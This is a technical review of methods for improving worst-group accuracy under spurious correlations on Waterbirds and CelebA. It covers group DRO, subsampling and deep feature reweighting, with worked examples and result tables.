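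ERM's 85.5% is more surprising. It is 22 points above the 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for ERM on Waterbirds, a gap much larger than any between methods in the table. Idrissi and colleagues searched over batch size, among other settings, and their best ERM network used batches of four images, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used 128. The two studies differ in too many ways to say whether batch size explains the gap. If ERM can reach 85.5% with careful tuning, group labels on the training images add only two to four points on Waterbirds. They seem to add more on CelebA, around five to seven points.

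Subsampling also depends less on regularisation. Idrissi and colleagues repeated the selection using only networks with a weak weight penalty and no early stopping. Averaged over these two datasets and two text datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points with group subsampling, 12.0 with group reweighting and 10.3 with group DRO. Subsampling would therefore be the safer choice for someone who can't run a long search for settings.

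Subsampling is also faster per pass, at a median of 5 minutes compared with 39 for group DRO. But training a single good network doesn't always take less computation. The best subsampled network on Waterbirds needed about 175 passes, or about 39,000 images if each pass covers only the 224 remaining images. The best group DRO network processed about 29,000 images in six passes. Subsampling saves time during the search, because every Waterbirds run lasted 360 passes regardless of method.

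### Why a smaller training set can be better

The result conflicts with the basic expectation in learning theory that more data should lower the error. Part of the explanation is that discarding images removes constraints that push a linear classifier towards the background. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation of where those constraints come from.

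They study linear classifiers that separate the training data perfectly with the widest possible margin. The position of such a boundary depends only on the examples in each class that are closest to the other class. A large group extends further from its centre than a small group with the same distribution. In a normal distribution, about one example in 3,498 lies more than 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 56 lies more than 2.1 above it.

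This spread matters most when the majority group of a class extends so far that it surrounds the minority group. The minority images then have no effect on the boundary, and the classifier is the same as if they didn't exist. In the two-feature version of the theory, this happens when

$$U(p)-U(m)\;\gtrsim\;d$$

where p and m are the sizes of the majority and minority groups, U(n) is the value that one example in n exceeds, and d is the distance between the centres of the two groups. Subsampling makes p equal to m, so the two groups spread equally far and both affect the boundary.

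The effect requires a distribution with tails. In a uniform distribution with the same standard deviation, the two extremes would be almost the same, at 1.73 and 1.67. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that, in this case, the classifier trained on all the data approaches the one that ignores the background, so discarding images does not help. Nagarajan and colleagues had suspected that large groups cause trouble because they contain more of the rare, hard examples, and this theory shows when that is true.

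But it probably explains only a small part of the gap on Waterbirds. For groups of 3,498 and 56 images, the formula requires the two backgrounds to be less than about 1.3 standard deviations apart. Since the classes must also be separable, the classifier's weight on the background can then be at most about a fifth of its weight on the bird. A ResNet-50 relies on the background much more than that.

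To check the theory on images, Chaudhuri and colleagues reduced the features of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 to the four directions with the most variation. A linear classifier trained on these reduced features had a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 66% with unbalanced data and 89% with balanced data. The distributions along the main direction had visible tails. These results fit the theory, but balanced data would also help simply because the background stops predicting the label. Chaudhuri and colleagues claim only that tails "might contribute" to the success of subsampling.

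### What group DRO minimises

Inverse-frequency weights depend only on the size of each group, so they can't account for a small group that is easy or a large one that is hard. Group DRO uses the losses themselves. If L_g(θ) is the average training loss on group g for a network with weights θ, it looks for

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

where the q's are non-negative weights that add up to 1. The two forms are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest loss. The second form is more useful in practice, since it turns the problem into training with weights that keep changing.

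### The algorithm, with one update worked out

Sagawa and colleagues start with equal weights and repeat five steps:

1. Choose one of the groups at random, each with the same probability.
2. Draw a training image from that group and compute its loss.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the image, with the size of the adjustment multiplied by the group's new weight.

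In practice, training uses batches of images instead of single ones. The table shows one update of all four weights, with a step size of 1 and invented losses.

| Group | Old weight | Loss | exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.25 | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.27 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.25 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.48 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.13 |

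The weighted loss rises from 0.68 to 1.00, closer to the largest group loss of 1.5. A second update with the same losses would raise the weight of waterbirds on land to 0.70. In training, though, the extra weight normally lowers that group's loss, and the other groups then catch up. With the step size of 0.1 that Idrissi and colleagues used, the first update would have raised the group's weight only from 0.25 to 0.27.

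Because each update multiplies the previous weight, a group's weight reflects its whole history of losses. An earlier version of the method put all the weight on the group with the highest current loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that version unstable in some settings, and it had no convergence guarantee. For convex losses, they prove that the error of their version shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. A ResNet-50's loss is not convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The weight updates add less than 5% to the running time.

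### When every training loss is close to zero

Group DRO has little to work with once a network fits all its training images. If the average loss is very small, the worst group's loss must be small too, since

$$\max_g L_g \;\le\; \frac{N}{n_{\min}}\times\text{average loss}$$

where n_min is the size of the smallest group. For Waterbirds, the factor is again 85.6. An average loss of 0.0001 means that no group has an average loss above 0.009. With losses this small, the exponentials in step 3 are all close to 1 and the weights stop changing. A network with zero loss on every image is a perfect solution for both ERM and group DRO, however badly it does on new images.

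Sagawa and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 to convergence with the usual weight penalty. On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with both group DRO and ERM. They conclude that group DRO brings no improvement here, but their Waterbirds results don't fit that conclusion. Group DRO reached 76.9% on the worst group and ERM 60.0%, although both networks classified all the training images correctly. Many different networks fit the training images perfectly, and the group weights early in training may affect which one the method finds. The argument above covers the minimum of the loss but not how training reaches it.

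### Group DRO with regularisation

The gains are much larger when the network can't fit every training image. Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO with the strong penalty and early stopping (after one pass through the data) that they had tried with ERM.

| Group DRO setting | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, trained to convergence | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
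| Strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Stopped after one pass | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Strong penalty, adjusted for group size | 93.7% | 90.5% | 93.4% | 87.8% |

ERM did worse than group DRO on the worst group with either form of regularisation, so regularisation alone doesn't explain these results. A regularised network has to misclassify some training images, and group DRO spreads these errors more evenly over the groups than ERM does. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group training accuracy was 97.5%, compared with 35.7% for ERM.

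### The adjustment for small groups

With the strong penalty, group DRO still had a gap between training and test accuracy, and the gap depended on group size. It was 15.4 points for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and 1.0 for the largest. Since test accuracy on waterbirds on land was 84.6%, the network must have classified all 56 of the group's training images correctly. That gives plain group DRO no basis for increasing the group's weight, even though the group has the lowest test accuracy.

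Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a term to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\left\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

The added term roughly estimates how much the loss will rise on new images. The square root comes from general theory, in which the difference between training and test loss shrinks at this rate as the sample grows. The engineer chooses the constant C using the validation set.

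For waterbirds on land, n = 56 and the term is 0.134C. For landbirds on land, n = 3,498 and it is 0.017C. C = 2 gave the best validation result in one comparison, and it makes the terms 0.27 and 0.03. The two groups therefore count as equally bad when the training loss is 0.23 lower for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land. With C = 4, the method overcompensated, and the larger groups did worse.

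The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points on Waterbirds, from 84.6% to 90.5%, but by only 1.1 points on CelebA. The smallest CelebA group has 1,387 images, so its adjustment term is just 0.027C, and the gap between training and test accuracy already varied less across groups before the adjustment.

The gain on Waterbirds came with a 2.9-point drop in average accuracy. On 4,795 new images with the same mix of groups as the training set, that drop would mean about 139 more errors. If waterbirds on land were the worst group both before and after, the gain would be about three fewer errors among their 56 images. The trade makes sense if the rare cases matter more than the common ones or might become common, but not for someone who expects the mix to stay the same and counts all errors equally.

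### Can the right weights replace group DRO?

In a broader comparison, Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties and stopping points for both reweighting and group DRO, and over C for group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% for reweighting and 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds, and 83.3% and 88.9% on CelebA. If each method had been tested on a separate sample, group DRO's leads would be about 2.0 and 1.5 times their standard errors, so they are suggestive at best. Idrissi and colleagues found no lead for group DRO on Waterbirds, but they don't list C among the settings they tuned.

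Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and under mild technical conditions, there is a fixed set of group weights for which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss. For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ, and its losses on two groups are θ² and 4(1 − θ)². The larger loss is lowest at θ = 2/3, where both losses are about 0.44. Weighted training also gives θ = 2/3 if the first group has weight 2/3 and the second has weight 1/3.

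But inverse-frequency weighting gives the groups equal weight, which yields θ = 0.8 and losses of 0.64 and 0.16. The higher loss is larger than it needs to be. The right weights depend on how hard each group is, and finding them requires solving the group DRO problem anyway.

If the loss isn't convex, there may be no right weights. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two data points and a loss curve for each. The following numbers illustrate the idea for three possible settings of a model.

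| Setting | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Group DRO picks B. With weights w and 1 − w on the two groups, the weighted loss is 1 − w for A, 0.6 for B and w for C. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or less, so for any weights, either A or C has a lower weighted loss than B.

The counterexample shows that reweighting can fail in principle, but not that it fails for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. It also doesn't apply when only the last, linear layer is trained. With the features fixed, cross-entropy is convex in that layer's parameters, so a suitable set of group weights exists as long as the parameters are bounded.

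The clearest practical difference between the methods is on a text dataset, MultiNLI, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never", which often appears in contradictions. Idrissi and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% for group DRO, 69.6% for reweighted groups and 68.9% for subsampled groups. Sagawa and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with reweighting slightly below ERM.

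Only about 7% of the MultiNLI training examples contain a negation word, so the spurious feature can't help with most of them. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, because it discards a lot of useful data to remove a weak correlation. On Waterbirds, every image has a background and 95% of the backgrounds match the bird type, which may be why the simple methods do so well there.

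### Groups that are only roughly right

Group DRO could fail if annotators label the wrong feature. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where the spurious feature is gender. They replaced the gender label with a related one, whether the person is wearing lipstick, and added labels for four distractors: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Two hair colours and five yes-or-no features made 64 groups.

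With the imperfect groups, group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same strong penalty. The imperfect groups therefore gave 84% of the gain over ERM that the correct groups gave.

If gender had been one of the five features, each original group would have been a combination of smaller groups, so its average loss could not have exceeded the highest average loss among them. Using lipstick instead of gender gives no such guarantee, and the result probably depends on how closely the two features are related. The experiment used a good substitute, so it doesn't show how well a poor one would work.

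### Wrong class labels

Group DRO is less robust to errors in the class labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* changed a random share of the training labels to the other class and trained group DRO on the altered data.

| Wrong labels in training | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 66.9% |
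| 20% | 54.3% | 59.5% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 54.8% |

Mislabelled images tend to have a high loss, and group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses. Unequal group sizes can make this problem much worse. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the engineer uses them to define the groups, about 350 landbirds on land would fall into the group "waterbirds on land", where only about 50 real ones would remain. About 87% of the group meant to represent these rare birds would then be mislabelled landbirds.

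This changes the practical case for group DRO more than newer methods with higher scores do. The same paper lists three later methods that also use group labels in training, with worst-group accuracies between 89.2% and 90.3% on clean Waterbirds labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* combines a worst-group loss with a penalty on differences between the average features of birds on land and birds on water. It reaches 91.2%, about the same as the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO in 2019.

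### What the labels cost

Waterbirds and CelebA include group labels, but ordinary photographs do not. In data with the same group proportions as Waterbirds, an annotator would look through about 86 images for each waterbird on land. With CelebA's proportions, it would be about 117 images for each blond man.

The annotator also has to know which feature to record. Each extra yes-or-no feature recorded as a precaution doubles the number of groups, and some groups may end up with hardly any images. Group DRO with the size adjustment would then give a lot of weight to groups of three or four images, and subsampling would cut every group to that size.

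Group labels on the validation images may be more useful than group labels on the training images. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group test accuracy fell by 10.4 points for subsampling groups, 14.9 for group DRO and 17.2 for reweighting groups, averaged over their four datasets. An engineer with a limited annotation budget would probably do well to label the validation images first.

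None of these methods can make up for a group with no training images. Inverse-frequency weighting would divide by zero, and subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no images. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, group DRO has only two groups to balance. These are the two classes, and the background still separates them perfectly.

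## Has the network learned the object, and is retraining its last layer enough?

If a ResNet-50 already recognises the waterbirds it misclassifies on land, retraining its last layer might be enough to correct the errors. To test whether it recognises them, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the background from the images.

### Birds on plain grey

They took the networks trained on their 50%, 95% and 100% versions of Waterbirds and tested each one on the usual test birds, pasted onto uniform grey. They also trained a fourth network only on images with grey backgrounds. Without scenery, the four groups reduce to the two classes, so the last column gives the accuracy on the worse class.

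| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worse class, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching backgrounds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching backgrounds | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching backgrounds | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network's training set had no birds on the wrong background, and the network misclassifies most such birds in the test set. On grey backgrounds, it does almost as well as the network trained only on grey backgrounds, so training with misleading backgrounds barely reduced its ability to recognise birds.

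The network in the bottom row scores 75.2% on ordinary pictures, about as badly as the network trained with 95% pairing, even though its training images could not have taught it that waterbirds go with water. Those images contained no scenery, and pretraining on ImageNet may already have taught it to associate ducks with ponds. A low worst-group score therefore doesn't prove that a network learned the pairing from its training set. Comparing the 95% network with the 50% network, which also trained on scenery, gives better evidence of that.

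Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% when the bird matched the background in 95% of training images and 36.1% when it matched in all of them, close to the figures for the original task. On scenery without birds, both networks scored about 93% on the worse class. A ResNet-50 will therefore use birds as a shortcut for classifying backgrounds as readily as it uses backgrounds to classify birds. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that backgrounds are easier for it to learn.

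### How bird and background combine in the output

To see why removing the scenery helps so much, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the network's class scores on three versions of each test image: the full picture, the bird alone and the scenery alone. The scores nearly add:

$$\text{score}(\text{bird},\text{scenery})\approx\text{score}(\text{bird alone})+\text{score}(\text{scenery alone})$$

Suppose positive scores favour "waterbird", a duck contributes +2 and a forest contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the image as "landbird". Against a grey background, the duck's +2 leads the network to classify it as "waterbird". The fit was judged from scatter plots, so this is an approximate description of one network on one dataset.

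Even if a classifier's score is the sum of a bird part and a background part, a new last layer may not be able to separate them. If one feature equals bird plus background and another equals background, the layer can isolate the bird by subtracting the second from the first. But if the network had only the first feature, any nonzero weight on it would count the background too.

Darbinyan and colleagues found that subtraction can undo much of the mixing of label and background information in the features of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. Using group labels, they fitted a linear map that split the 2,048 features into a part for the label, a part for the background and a remainder. A linear classifier on the label part reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 60.2% for an ordinary linear classifier on all the features. Keeping only the 20 directions in which the label part varied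 most raised the accuracy to 81.7%. Since a last layer also computes weighted sums of the features, it could in principle do the same.

### When the object can't be recovered

The bird experiments used a pretrained network, which had already learned a lot about birds before training on Waterbirds. To remove this advantage, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 from random weights on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top. The bottom half, which defined the label, showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The digit on top matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

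After training, a new linear classifier was fitted to the network's features, using held-out images in which the two halves were unrelated. When the halves had matched in 95% or 99% of the training images, this classifier identified the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on bottom halves alone, for all three kinds of picture. So a few training images with mismatched halves were enough for the network to learn the harder feature.

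With 100% matching, the original networks got 0% accuracy on the worst group. Refitting the last layer recovered the 7s and 9s, and the coats and dresses, with high accuracy, but not the cars and trucks. In the car and truck images, a very simple feature was perfectly correlated with a much harder one, the setting in which Shah and colleagues had found extreme simplicity bias.

A control experiment makes the other two cases less impressive. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digits only, then fitted a linear classifier to its features for the bottom halves. The classifier scored 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles, although the network had never trained on any of them. With 100% matching, the networks trained on both halves clearly beat these scores only on the 7s and 9s, where they reached 99%. For clothes, general-purpose features learned from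 digits could explain the whole result.

In a third experiment, a small network learned to sort coloured digits into five classes, each with a usual colour. The experiment measures the decline as exceptions to these colours disappear.

| Digits in their usual colour | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
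| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Training without any link between colour and class gave 94.5%. Strong correlations therefore damage what the network learns about the digit, but far less than one would infer from its ordinary accuracy.

### Deep feature reweighting, step by step

The same refitting, applied to real benchmarks, is deep feature reweighting (DFR). On Waterbirds it works as follows:

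1. Train a ResNet-50 on all the training images with ordinary ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer. Run the validation images through the rest of the network and save the 2,048 features of each one.
3. Keep all the images from the smallest validation group and draw an equal number at random from each of the others.
4. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fit a logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights.
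5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and average the weights.

With labels y of +1 and −1 and m images per group, step 4 finds

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{4m}\sum_{i=1}^{4m}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot\phi(x_i)+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{2048}|w_j|$$

This form of penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which matters because there are only 532 images for 2,048 weights. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7%, about five points lower. Kirichenko and colleagues choose λ by fitting on half of the validation set and testing on the other half, then refit on all of it.

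Averaging the ten sets of weights gives the same result as averaging the ten classifiers' scores, because the scores are linear in the weights. Averaging also uses more of the data than a single draw does. Each draw includes all 266 validation waterbirds but only 133 of the 467 landbirds on land, while ten draws together include about 97% of those landbirds.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
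|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| DFR | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

The worst-group gap on Waterbirds shrinks from 23.2 points to 1.3. Average accuracy falls by about four points, and some fall is inevitable once the classifier stops using the background cue. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy in the same comparison was 91.4%, which differs from DFR's by about one standard error if the worst group is one of the waterbird groups.

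The starting network has little effect on worst-group accuracy once the last layer is refitted. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and image augmentation on Waterbirds. Over eight settings, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% under ERM, and from 88.0% to 93.1% after the last layer was refitted. The 24.1% came from a stronger weight penalty, so at least part of the harm such penalties do under ERM is in the last layer.

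Retraining more of the network on the same few hundred images didn't help. Replacing the last block of layers with a freshly trained one gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.7%, and retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6%.

### Why held-out images work better

By the end of ERM training, the network has partly memorised the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so their features are already easy to classify. A new last layer fitted to those features can rely on the same memorised details, so the fitting may do little to reduce the weight on background features. Images the network hasn't seen produce features more like those of the test images.

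Kirichenko and colleagues show this in a plot of the features, where the minority groups in the reused training data are separated from the same groups in the test data. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) developed the same idea independently in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. In their plot, the minority groups of Waterbirds are easier to separate from the majority groups when the images are new to the network.

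Both plots reduce 2,048 dimensions to two, so a controlled comparison is more convincing. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on three kinds of balanced data. For the second kind, they trained the extractor without the exceptions and used them only to refit the last layer.

| Images for the new last layer | Images per group, Waterbirds | Worst group, Waterbirds | Images per group, CelebA | Worst group, CelebA |
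|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images, reused | 56 | 90.2% | 1,387 | 80.7% |
| Training images, exceptions new to the extractor | 56 | 89.9% | 1,387 | 89.0% |
| Validation images | 133 | 92.9% | 182 | 88.3% |

On CelebA, the evidence strongly favours retraining the last layer on images the network has not seen. Leaving images of blond men out of the extractor's training data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.3 points, and retraining with 182 images of blond men from the validation set worked better than using 1,387 that the network had already trained on.

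The Waterbirds results are weak evidence that the last layer should be retrained on images the network has not already trained on. Leaving the minority-group images out of the network's initial training and using them only to retrain the last layer made no difference to worst-group accuracy, although Kirichenko and colleagues write that this version did better on every dataset. Retraining on the validation set gave worst-group accuracy 2.7 points higher than reusing the training images, but the validation set also has more than twice as many waterbirds on land.

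*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) also reports a substantial gain from holding out part of the training set and lists the reason as an open question.

### How many rare birds does DFR use?

DFR fits its weights to 189 images of waterbirds on land, the rarest group, with 56 from the training set and 133 from the validation set. Group DRO uses the validation set only to choose settings, so it fits its weights to just the 56 training images of these birds. When DFR uses only the training images, its worst-group accuracy is 90.2%, slightly below group DRO's 91.4%, and the difference is again within sampling error.

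That affects how to interpret the 92.9%, because if the 1,199 validation images had the same mix as the training set, only about 14 would be waterbirds on land, and each balanced draw would contain only 56 images. An evenly split validation set isn't essential, since DFR also succeeds on CelebA, where the validation set has the same mix as the training set. But CelebA is so large that even a group making up 1% of the validation set has 182 images.

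Nguyen and colleagues need no extra data because they split the training set. In one experiment on Waterbirds, they trained the extractor by ERM on 70% of the images and fitted the last layer to the other 30% with group DRO. A random 30% would contain about 17 waterbirds on land. Group DRO is less prone to overfit such small groups when it trains only a single linear layer, and training the extractor requires no group labels.

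### Refitting the last layer on ImageNet-9

Waterbirds pairs birds with backgrounds artificially, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tried DFR on a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet. As a baseline, they fitted a nine-class last layer to the original ImageNet-9 training images. This model scored 92% on objects on black backgrounds and 86% on Mixed-Rand, which puts objects on random backgrounds. They then refitted the last layer on Mixed-Rand training images, alone or together with the originals.

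Both versions improved accuracy on Mixed-Rand, on objects against a black background and on objects pasted over paintings. The combined version lost little accuracy on the original images. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the background of a test image with one of seven others, the baseline's prediction stayed the same 87.5% of the time and the combined version's 93.1%.

They also counted how often the prediction on Mixed-Rand matched the class of the background, which fell from 14.8% to 11.2% after refitting on Mixed-Rand alone. They describe these as cases where the prediction matched the background and not the object, but a network that is 86% accurate makes errors on only 14% of images, less than the 14.8% reported. The count probably includes the one image in nine whose object and background share a class. If so, subtracting those images leaves background errors on about 4% of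 images before refitting and 1% or less afterwards, a larger proportional improvement than the fall from 14.8% to 11.2%.

### Did the features come from ERM or from pretraining?

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that ERM learns the core features well enough, and that the problem is how the last layer weights them. On Waterbirds, though, the features could have been present before ERM training began. To check this, they applied DFR to three ResNet-50 feature extractors.

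| Extractor | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights, no further training | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Random weights, then ERM | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet weights, then ERM | 92.9% | 88.3% |

A network that had never trained on the Waterbirds training set reached 88.7% with a new last layer. ERM on the 4,795 training images added about four points. Starting from random weights, the same images were far too few to learn what a waterbird looks like, and a new last layer could not make up for it. The 92.9% therefore shows mainly that ERM on skewed data didn't destroy the knowledge of birds that came from ImageNet. (The 88.7% is also higher than the 83% or so that Darbinyan and colleagues call an upper bound for these features. Their bound applies to linear fits without a penalty.)

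CelebA is better evidence for the original claim. Starting from random weights, the feature extractor trained on it learned hair colour despite the strong correlation between hair colour and gender. Retraining the last layer on those features gave a worst-group accuracy of 85.0%, much better than with ImageNet features alone.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether group DRO learns better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After DFR refitted the last layer of each, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90% for group DRO. Across six image and text datasets, no method designed for rare groups beat ERM by more than one or two points after DFR. DFR also couldn't improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that group DRO works mostly by finding a good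 last layer.

The Waterbirds result in that comparison was almost inevitable, because both networks started from features that already gave 88% worst-group accuracy before any training on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues make the same point and warn against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning. The similar result on CelebA is stronger evidence.

### Better networks, better features

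If the features limit what a new last layer can do, better networks should raise the limit. Izmailov and colleagues applied DFR to 78 models trained on Waterbirds with different architectures and kinds of pretraining. Worst-group accuracy after DFR rose almost exactly linearly with ERM's average accuracy, by 3.9 points for every point of average accuracy. Before DFR the relation was much looser, and many models had a worst-group accuracy of around 20% regardless of their average accuracy.

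ConvNeXt Large achieved the best result after pretraining on a 22,000-class version of ImageNet and further training on the usual 1,000 classes. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.9% with ERM alone and 97.2% after DFR. A version without the further ImageNet training reached 94% with no Waterbirds training and 94.3% with it. Izmailov and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the 22,000 classes include many of the Waterbirds species.

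Convolutional networks and vision transformers followed the same trend. With the architecture fixed to ResNet-50, pretraining mattered much more. After DFR, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 56% when training started from random weights and 94% when it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet with labels. Three kinds of pretraining without labels gave between 85% and 89%.

Refitting the last layer closes most of the gap on Waterbirds, but most of the remaining errors come from the features. Replacing a ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt Large cut the worst-group error after DFR from about 7% to 3%.

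The features' limits are clearer on other tasks. In a 62-class task on satellite photographs, which look nothing like ImageNet, the best model of Izmailov and colleagues reached only 50.6% accuracy in its worst region after DFR. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chooses the shape's class in 21.4% of the cases where it chooses either. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the last layer on ImageNet pictures whose natural textures had been painted over, but training the whole network on those pictures gives 81.4%.

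### Fewer group labels, and wrong ones

DFR needs group labels for only a few hundred images, but those labels must be correct. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) shows in theory and in experiments that errors in the background labels undermine both subsampling and reweighting of the last layer's training data. The paper's own method doesn't use these labels, and it beat the leading methods that rely on them when only 5% of the training labels were wrong.

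A 5% error rate in background labels is enough to leave a group-balanced set skewed if the images are mixed like the Waterbirds training set. The group marked "waterbirds on land" would contain about 53 birds that are on land and 53 that are on water, and about half of the group marked "landbirds on water" would also be mislabelled. After balancing by these labels, about three quarters of the birds would still be on their usual background. In a validation set split evenly between backgrounds, the same error rate would leave each group about 95% correctly labelled.

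Other work reduces the number of labels needed. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* finds that balancing only the classes when refitting is a strong baseline. Its main method selects held-out images on which the network's predictions differ from those of a more regularised version, such as one stopped early in training. Refitting on these images used no group labels, needed class labels for less than 3% of the held-out images, and came close to DFR's results. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, instead look for images whose class score is near zero, meaning the prediction is uncertain, because these often include exceptions to the usual pairing.

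### Learning the examples for the last layer

Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, go a step further and change the features that the last layer trains on. The extractor stays fixed. On Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, the method starts with the features of 16 training images per class and treats those numbers as adjustable. Each of 40 rounds has four steps:

1. Find the 64 validation images in each class with the highest loss.
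2. Take 15 training steps with the last layer on the adjustable features, and measure the resulting layer's loss on the hard images.
3. Change the adjustable features in the direction that lowers this loss, and return to step 2, 15 times in all.
4. Train the actual last layer on the changed features.

If H stands for the adjustable features and W′(H) for the last layer after the trial steps, the third step is

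$$H\leftarrow H-\eta\,\nabla_H\,L_{\text{hard}}\big(W'(H)\big)$$

where η is a step size. To see what the changes meant, Yazdan Parast and colleagues ran a version of the method on CLIP features and turned the results back into pictures with an image generator. Waterbirds on water had moved towards waterbirds on land, and landbirds on land towards landbirds on water. The method had in effect produced more of the rare groups, at least in the examples they print.

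The method's worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA, compared with 92.3% and 88.3% for DFR in the paper's table. The Waterbirds difference is smaller than the sampling error, and the original DFR paper's figure of 92.9% is even closer to 93.1%. The method outperformed DFR by 4.4 points on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs in unfamiliar surroundings, but that test set has only 460 pictures, and each worst-group figure has a standard error of about three points.

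The method's main advantage over DFR is therefore that it fits the last layer without group labels, though it still uses them to choose its settings. It also benefits from the Waterbirds validation set's even split between land and water backgrounds. If that set had the training set's mix, at most about 14 of the 64 hardest waterbirds could be on land.

Like DFR, the method can only use the features the extractor provides, as Yazdan Parast and colleagues acknowledge. It raised worst-group accuracy from 82.7% to 92.6% on a ConvNeXt fine-tuned on Waterbirds, and from 68.4% to 80.5% on frozen features from a large CLIP model.

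## Can the gap be closed without group labels on the training images?

A network that relies on the background makes many of its mistakes on images with misleading backgrounds. The strongly penalised ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained by ERM misclassified 36 of the 56 waterbirds on land in its own training set. Someone without group labels could therefore train such a network and use the images it misclassifies as a rough substitute for the minority groups.

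*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* works out how good this substitute is in a simple case. Suppose the background matches the label in a proportion ρ of the images, and the network's prediction follows the background in all but a proportion ε of them. The network then misclassifies a proportion ε of the majority and 1 − ε of the minority, so the minority's share of its errors is

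$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

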